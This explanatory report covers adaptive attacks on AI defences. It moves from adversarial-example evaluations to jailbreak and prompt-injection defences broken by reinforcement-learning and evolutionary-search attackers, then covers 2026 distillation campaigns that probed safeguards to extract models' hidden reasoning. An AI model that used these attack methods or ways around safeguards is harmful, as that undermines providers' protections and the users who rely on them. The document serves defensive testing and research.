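In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detectors of adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers, all accepted at the ICLR conference and presented as resistant to white-box attackers. Seven mainly made the gradient useless to an attacker, which is much easier than making the model hard to fool.

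Suppose the toy fraud filter rounds both inputs to whole numbers before computing the score. For the blocked order (4, 2), a small change to either input leaves the score at 4, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the direction. The unrounded formula leads to (2.4, 1.2), as before, and the filter rounds this order to (2, 1) and accepts it.

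The seven defences hid the gradient in several ways, each of which had a remedy:

| What the defence did | Why the usual attack failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Converted the input in steps, as rounding does | The gradient was zero or wrong | Use a smooth function in place of the steps when calculating the gradient |
| Changed the input or model at random | Each gradient fitted only one random draw | Average the gradient over many draws |
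| Put the input through a long repair process | The gradient vanished or grew without limit | Ignore the process when calculating the gradient, or search among inputs it leaves unchanged |

With these remedies, accuracy on altered pictures fell to 0% for four of the seven defences, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the last. One of the four randomly rescaled and shifted each picture. Its designers had called an attack that covered many of these random choices "computationally impossible", but averaging the gradient over such choices reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

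The other two defences used adversarial training, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not disprove the claims made for them. Those claims were modest, since the two models classified only 47% and 15% of the altered pictures correctly.

There was reason to doubt thermometer encoding, one of the failed defences, before anyone designed a new attack. It turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial images prepared on a different model. A white-box attacker can do everything that an attacker with a surrogate can, so a white-box attack that does worse must be flawed. A better white-box attack reduced accuracy to 30%, whereas adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%. The encoding had made the model weaker, because the attack used to train the model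 rarely found the harmful changes.

### Guidelines, and thirteen more defences

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned such experience into guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Under these guidelines, designers should state which attacker a defence is meant to stop and assume that this attacker knows how the defence works. A defence may depend on a secret only if the owner can easily replace the secret and attackers can't work it out from queries. A cryptographic key can meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

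The guidelines include a long checklist, but Carlini and colleagues warn against following it mechanically. They expect some useless defences to pass every item, and some of the strongest known defences do not. A defence's designer has to ask why existing attacks fail and then try to build an attack that succeeds.

By 2020, nearly all new defences were published with a test against attackers who knew the defence, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined whether these tests were good enough. The team chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported the results for all of them. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of every defence to substantially below what had been claimed. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks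 worked, and the designers of the thirteenth did not reply.

The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without considering how their own defence differed. Some had combined several protections, but only one or two of them mattered, so attacking those was enough.

Other evaluations had given the attack a poor measure of progress. Suppose an attacker of the toy filter tries only to make an order smaller. For the order (1, 8), even a size of zero leaves a score of 2, and the filter still blocks it. This failure isn't evidence that the filter is hard to evade, because the attacker was only minimising size. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a good defence-aware test can't be automated, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences.

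The thirteen defences were not a random sample, so their failures don't show that every defence fails. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly to large models, protects only against the kinds of input changes used in training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Twelve defences for language models

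Researchers who protect language models mostly went back to testing against fixed lists of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of these researchers' defences. Some were meant to stop *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get harmful content that the developer wants the model to refuse, and the others were meant to stop prompt injection.

All the attacks repeat the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. They differ in who or what proposes the text:

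- A gradient attack calculates which replacement tokens would make the wanted output more likely. The researchers found this method unreliable for language models and used it on only one defence.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model submits a text, sees the response and a score, and revises the text over five rounds. It does this in 32 separate sessions per case and learns from the sessions that scored best.
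- In evolutionary search, a language model rewrites promising texts from a growing collection, and a second model rates the results from 1 to 10. Each search could use up to 800 queries.
- More than 500 people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's actions after each submission.

The automated attacks gave these results:

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
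|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions | Evolutionary search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Evolutionary search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
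| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Evolutionary search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | Evolutionary search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | Evolutionary search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | Evolutionary search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Evolutionary search | 71% |
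| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | Evolutionary search | 95% |

The gradient attack also beat RPO, in 96% of cases. For most of the twelve defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters come from agents that used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while MELON's agent used Llama 3.3.

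In a test of the defence MELON, an attacking model that learned from MELON's responses but had no other information about it succeeded 76% of the time. When the model also had information about how MELON worked, it wrote instructions that took effect only in the run that included the user's request, and its success rate rose to 95%.

A fixed attack can also make a useless defence look perfect. AgentDojo, the set of simulated office and travel tasks used for most of these tests, comes with a standard attack that never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. Any defence added to this model would therefore have shown an attack success rate of zero. Evolutionary search succeeded 75% of the time on the unprotected model and between 47% and 81% of the time with the various defences, so the headline figure of over 90% doesn't hold for every model. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget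 would overcome GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters, but with it the agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

In 29 scenarios that both human participants and an evolutionary search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in each one, while the program succeeded in 69%. However, this compares a crowd of up to 500 people with one run of the program. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

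The contest also shows that a defence can fail and still slow attackers down. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% with it.

### What these results leave open

The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and used different benchmarks for different defences, so the success rates can't be used to rank the twelve defences. They also did not limit computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken rather than how much effort it would take. People who argue that real attackers are weaker can fairly ask how much effort the attacks needed. On AgentDojo, successful attacks often needed few queries. The median successful search took between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence, though these medians exclude failed searches.

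The attackers targeting the filters also received each filter's confidence score, which a real service might hide. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, planted text could not have changed such a plan. They add that these defences suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

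Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) studied a related group of defences, which enforce rules outside the model, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. For example, a rule might let an agent send email only to the user's contacts, whatever the model has read. They warn that researchers have tested these defences mostly on fixed attacks, as was once the case with the twelve defences.

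Narisetty and colleagues tested one defence, Progent, on AgentDojo with a small open model. Progent reduced the success rate of the standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. But a defence-aware attack should do at least as well as one that ignores the defence. The lower figure may be due to chance, or the new attack may have been weak. They used only one hand-written template and describe the result as a single small data point.

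*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that protection outside the model held up better. It tested nine arrangements of defences with a program that made more than 20,000 attacks, revising them over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response for secrets before the user saw it, let none through in 15,000 attacks. An attacker who knew about the filter would try to make the model spell or encode a secret in a way the filter doesn't recognise, so how much this result shows depends on how many of the attacks did that.

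Models themselves have become much harder to breach with old attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on the newest models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks collected in a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Even the only feedback-using attacker with publicly available code rarely succeeded.

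To find out whether the problem was solved, Kurakin and colleagues built a stronger attacker from teams of AI agents that search in parallel, share notes and see one another's best attempts. In 100 simulated tasks, the agents tried to make the target carry out a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a health measurement during a tutoring booking. Some attacks still succeeded against the most robust models, and every target was easier to attack when the agents used a more capable model. An owner may therefore have to retest an unchanged defence when better attacking models appear.

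Because the chosen action is harmless, the test measures whether the model follows instructions it should ignore when its knowledge of what is dangerous cannot help it. The same model might refuse to send out a password. The researchers also switched off Gemini's protections outside the model, so the results do not measure the risk of a complete product.

### How to run the test

Suppose the shop with the toy filter refuses to evaluate any order within 0.3 of an earlier one and wants to test this protection. An assessor can proceed as follows:

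1. **State the claim.** "An attacker with 20 accounts and 500 queries will succeed with fewer than 5% of blocked orders" is a claim that a test can disprove, provided it also says how far the attacker may change an order. The claim should cover honest users too. *CoER* (2026), a paper on a defence for agents, describes a case in which the agent avoided a planted instruction but then failed to complete the user's task.
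2. **Assume that the attacker knows the defence.** The testers get the rule, the distance of 0.3 and the code. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses this standard and withholds only secret credentials.
3. **List the remaining feedback.** The shop still reveals whether it accepts, blocks or refuses to evaluate an order, and perhaps how long it takes.
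4. **Attack the weakest step.** The similarity rule does nothing against orders 0.4 apart, so the testers can start with larger steps. If a system has several protections, they should test each one separately before they attack the whole.
5. **Raise the budget until success levels off.** The testers double the number of queries until this no longer helps, then start again from different orders, since a single search can get stuck. Evolutionary search in *The Attacker Moves Second* usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, but its designers expected several parallel searches to do better.
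6. **Check that the attack itself works.** The checks below can reveal a faulty attack before anyone mistakes it for a strong defence.
7. **Add human testers.** They should know how the defence works and see its responses. Nasr and colleagues advise designers to spend time attacking their own defence by hand, because they are often in the best position to find its weaknesses.
8. **Publish the curve.** A case counts as a success if any of the attacks succeeded. The settings and the code belong with the curve.

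The last step counts cases because averages for separate attacks may not show how much the attacks achieve together. If one attack succeeds on orders 1 to 50 and another on orders 51 to 100, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on all 100.

If the shop changes its rule after the test, the testers have to attack the new version. *CoER* trains its defence against an attacking model, then trains the attacker further against the final, frozen defence as a separate test.

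Most of these checks come from the 2019 guidelines:

| Check | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| The attack works when the defence is switched off | The attack has an error |
| Larger permitted changes never lower its success | The search gets stuck |
| With unlimited changes, it always succeeds | The search or its measure of progress is wrong |
| A white-box attack does at least as well as one that sees only answers | The defence hides the gradient |
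| Random changes don't succeed where the attack fails | The search misses easy solutions |
| The attack works when a randomised defence uses the same random numbers each time | The attack fails for a reason other than randomness |
| A new attack beats a defence that others have already broken | The new attack may never work on anything |

Automated scores also need checking. Nasr and colleagues let their attacking model set the phrase that StruQ's model should produce, and the attacking model learned to repeat a string many times. The target tended to repeat the string back, which raised the score without showing anything useful about the defence. The researchers therefore checked successful attacks by hand.

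*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares two attackers. One doesn't know the defence and uses a fixed pop-up. The other knows the defence's prompts and decision rules and gets up to ten rounds of feedback. The difference between their results measures the combined effect of knowledge and feedback. To separate the two effects, a tester could add a third attacker who gets the same feedback but no information about the defence.

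### What a run of failed attacks proves

Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success, and all of them fail. The probability of this is (1 − p)^100. The highest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

If all 100 attempts fail, the true success rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%. For other numbers of attempts, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. To show that the rate is below 1%, the testers need 299 failures in a row, and for 0.1% they need 2,995.

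A low rate per attempt can also add up to a high risk. If each attempt has a 1% chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |

One hundred failed attacks prove little about a defence's security. If the true success rate is 3%, an attacker who makes another 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

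Real attempts are seldom independent. A hundred rewordings of one idea may all fail for the same reason, so testers learn less from them than from a hundred different ideas. Random testing also misses rare weaknesses that an attacker might look for deliberately. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure.

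The formula can also overstate the risk, because some cases may be much harder than others. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an automated attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figures would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100. An attacker who learns from each failure can instead succeed more often than the formula predicts. An owner who wants to know the risk after 100 attempts therefore needs testers to make 100 attempts on each case.

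## Distillation campaigns against commercial language models

In 2026, US developers of language models accused competitors, most of them Chinese, of copying their models through thousands of fake accounts. The cases are examples of model extraction outside the laboratory, in which attackers and providers reacted to each other over several months. Almost all the figures come from the providers, who have a commercial interest in the dispute and have published little of the evidence behind them.

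Google reported in February that one campaign had sent its models more than 100,000 prompts. The campaigns in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, were much larger. The company accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
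|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |

DeepSeek's interest in grading shows that a copier can use a model's judgements as well as its text, because grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

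Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A provider that waits a few weeks after a release to add protection would therefore leave the new model exposed to copiers during that time.

### What the averages mean for account limits

The 16 million exchanges went through 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account. A programmer who sends Claude 30 requests a day would reach that number in just over three weeks. A limit that allowed for this programmer's use would hardly have affected the average fraudulent account. With a limit of 100 exchanges per account, the copiers would have needed 160,000 accounts for the same number of exchanges, but the programmer would have reached the limit on the fourth day.

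The average may hide a few very busy accounts, which a limit would catch. Later campaigns also differed greatly in how hard they used each account. The first three rows below use figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and the last uses OpenAI's figures as given in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
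|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 860 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot AI, forwarded customer requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, July | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 2 days | about 2 |

Alibaba's accounts each sent a request about every 100 seconds around the clock. With a daily limit of 100 requests per account, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts to send the same number of requests. That limit would not have affected the average account in the other three campaigns.

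Providers therefore have to recognise accounts that belong to the same campaign. In February, Anthropic listed the signs it looks for, including shared payment methods, synchronized timing, repetitive prompts, and huge volumes of requests about a few skills that are valuable for training. One request for a careful data analysis is harmless by itself, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are much harder to explain as ordinary use.

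### How the copiers adapted

Anthropic's bans did not stop the copiers. According to Just Security, new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours. Many belonged to proxy services, which resell access in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Alibaba had two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) reports Anthropic's earlier estimate that Alibaba's campaign involved 28.8 million conversations through 25,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic had counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The increase could reflect more copying, better detection, or both.

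The clearest use of feedback was an attempt to extract Claude's reasoning. Current language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers usually show users only a summary because the full text is valuable for training other models. Anthropic reports that one developer sent over 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to obtain the full text. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the developer used the successful methods in a larger campaign. An attacker needs only one reliable method, so the high rejection rate gave Anthropic little protection against that campaign.

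Safeguards on one model can also lead copiers to switch to another. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. It gave up after Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse, and its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's model, which they judged less well protected. If Anthropic had counted only attacks on Fable, it would have concluded that the safeguards worked without noticing the switch to other models.

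Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the exchanges for training. These requests came from people with real tasks, so their content looked ordinary. The customers probably didn't know that another company was receiving their data, which included working passwords and police records.

Some copiers used purchased conversations instead of sending their own queries. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought recorded conversations from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that people used to access Claude. A provider can act against such a service, but it has no account to ban if the buyer never contacts the provider. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that purchased logs make copying hard to stop entirely.

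### Government warnings and China's reply

On 23 April, the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) quotes the memorandum's finding that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale copying.

On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a more detailed warning (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

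The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, inferring this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the amount of text a company collected doesn't show how much that text improved its models. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so the entry is either wrong or refers to later versions of R1 and V3.

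NSA, CISA and FBI recommended three measures:

- Look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.
- Subtly alter the answers to suspected copiers, so that the text is less useful for training.
- Share information with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers.

The second measure could give honest customers worse answers without their knowing that a detector had flagged them. Copiers may also notice the worse answers, since the advisory reports that they test answer quality to detect countermeasures. It also reports that they automatically switch to another access route when a provider blocks one. This switching is a reason for the third measure, because each provider sees only part of a campaign spread over several companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already working together against distillation, according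 to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*.

ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that China's commerce ministry denied the accusations and said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". A foreign ministry spokesperson asked the US to stop making false accusations.

### The attempt to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning

On 30 September, OpenAI published its account of a campaign that had begun in early July. The campaign rose to 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, and OpenAI stopped it by 28 July. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* adds that a wider investigation found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts.

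The target was again the model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's system encrypts this text and gives it to the customer's program, which returns it with the next request so that the model can continue its work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators tried to get the models to reproduce the protected text, in some cases by bringing it into a different conversation, and that they did not break the encryption or enter a database.

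OpenAI closed the route that had allowed this reuse and added a check that holds back output that might contain protected reasoning. Independent researchers had found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at about the same time. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks after the three companies acknowledged their report.

OpenAI linked a core group of the users to Moonshot but was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to one operation. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, observes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. OpenAI also gave no success rate. Business Today raises the possibility that the campaign helped Moonshot train Kimi K3. Moonshot released that model on 16 July, more than a week before the large bursts of requests, so the bursts can't have contributed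 to it, although earlier copying might have. Moonshot denied in July that it had used distillation to produce K3.

### Anthropic's October defences

On 12 October, Anthropic announced a set of defences that reduce different parts of what a copier needs:

| Defence | What it reduces |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on where reasoning text can travel | Feedback: the hidden reasoning a copier can recover |
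| Two-stage classifier | Feedback: the number of extraction requests that get a useful answer |
| Account bans | Query budget: the supply of accounts |
| Usage caps | Query budget: the requests available to suspected abusers |
| Charges for blocked requests | Query budget: the number of failed attempts a copier can afford |

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes the restrictions. With Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created since 31 August can't change certain parts of a conversation that came before the model's reasoning. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read reasoning from the newer ones. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can reuse the reasoning. Legitimate programs can still continue their conversations, but some developers had to rewrite software that edited earlier messages.

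The classifier checks requests for direct or indirect attempts to reveal the reasoning. Anthropic had internal and external teams attack it, then fixed the weaknesses they found. As with similarity detectors, each rejection still gives the attacker feedback. The bans and charges are meant to make it harder to collect thousands of rejections.

Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours of the start of a campaign. Since 24 September, it has also charged for some requests that it blocks before the model answers. The charge raises the cost of a flagged query in Debenedetti and colleagues' formula. At a hypothetical five cents per request, testing 12,000 methods would cost at most $600, which is little for a company that trains language models. The charge will matter more to someone who needs millions of attempts. In September, Anthropic also reported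 that proxy services use stolen credit cards and other companies' API keys, so the victims of those thefts may pay some of the charges.

### The claimed fall of 90 to 99%

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says "early evidence" suggests that the new defenses reduced the data harvested by copiers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports more specifically that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower" than before. Copiers can also train a model on final answers, so a 99% fall in extracted reasoning doesn't imply an equal fall in copying.

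Anthropic made these measurements on its own platform, and nobody has independently audited them. The company can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose copiers used to extract 100 units of reasoning, all by methods Anthropic could detect. If they now extract 5 units by those methods and 20 by a new one that Anthropic doesn't notice, the measured fall is 95% but the real fall is 75%. Copiers may also have moved to other providers, as Zhipu partly did. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will withstand new methods.

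Anthropic also claims a false positive rate below 0.1%. If this rate applies to single requests, a business that sends 100,000 legitimate requests a day could have up to 100 of them blocked. As with any detector of rare attacks, many of the blocked users could be honest, and some may now be charged for blocked requests.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic bears costs too, having turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. This suggests that Anthropic takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how well the defences work.

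### OpenAI's test against adaptive attackers

On 20 November, OpenAI published results from a more controlled test in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. They succeeded in 54.0% of attempts on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) adds that six models served as attackers. Their success rate at extracting reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

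OpenAI's safeguards resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI trained the model to refuse extraction requests and added classifiers for requests and answers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, the system also discards the model's reasoning if someone has changed the earlier messages it was based on.

A low success rate hinders someone copying a model more than someone who wants a single forbidden answer. If the two averages applied to every request, collecting a million pieces of earlier reasoning would have taken about 1.9 million requests before the change and 500 million after it. But one method may work much more often than the average, and the developer that tested 12,000 methods on Claude was looking for such a method. OpenAI's test was also internal, so its results depend on how good its attackers were.

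OpenAI has also continued to ban accounts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the company acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, with a marked increase over the summer. Attempts therefore continued, but the increase could also reflect better detection.

### How much copying helps a competitor

Anthropic argued in February that the rapid progress of the accused companies depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from US models. In September, it added that its own experiments had produced large gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It gave no figures for these gains, so they are hard to compare with what a competitor would gain from its own data and training.

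The number of exchanges is a poor guide to that benefit. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report. Those 150,000 answers could matter a great deal if they taught DeepSeek's model a skill it lacked, or very little if the company already had better data. Copying also requires a capable model to train and the computing power to train it, and Anthropic says that copying at this scale requires advanced chips.

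OpenAI's November study gives some evidence about the value of hidden reasoning. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on another model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy was trained on the exact reasoning, and the other on what users normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. After this stage, the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. After further reinforcement learning, it stayed ahead only when both copies could use the largest amount of computing tested, according to OKdiario. With less computing, the copy trained on summaries did better.

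OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of dangerous skills. But the result suggests that a copier can learn much of the same from ordinary answers, which a provider can't hide from paying customers. Javaheri and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning removed most of the harm that antidistillation sampling did to a copy. Neither result shows how much a company like Moonshot gained overall. Measuring that would require comparing the same model trained with and without the copied text, and only the accused companies could do this with their own models.

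### Whether it is theft

In February, Anthropic accused the three companies of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported this as a violation of corporate law, but breaking a contract is not theft. Using stolen credit cards or API keys would be a crime whatever the purpose, but that accusation mainly concerns the proxy services, and a prosecutor would have to show what their customers knew. A company that bought recorded conversations may never have accepted Anthropic's terms.

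Distillation itself is legal and common. Techzine points out that in October 2024 OpenAI encouraged developers to distil its models through its own service. The providers therefore object to copying without permission, and critics reply that the providers did not always ask permission either. Tom's Hardware notes the argument that OpenAI and Anthropic trained their own models on pirated books and articles collected from the web. It also cites a newspaper claim that Thinking Machines, a US company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data. None of this would excuse fraud, but it weakens the claim that learning from another company's work is wrong in itself.

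The companies making these accusations also have much to gain from them. Techzine argues that to earn back their investments, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic need products that competitors can't easily reproduce. Anthropic also has a political interest, because it supports US restrictions on chip exports. If Chinese companies owe their progress to copying, that progress is weaker evidence that the restrictions have failed. Semafor reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called distillation a technical problem, but the company has since asked for more cooperation with governments.

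The accusations could be true despite these interests, and only the providers can see the traffic on their own systems. An independent examiner with access to the logs could check the attribution to particular companies and the claimed fall in extraction, while keeping the customers' data and the detection rules secret.
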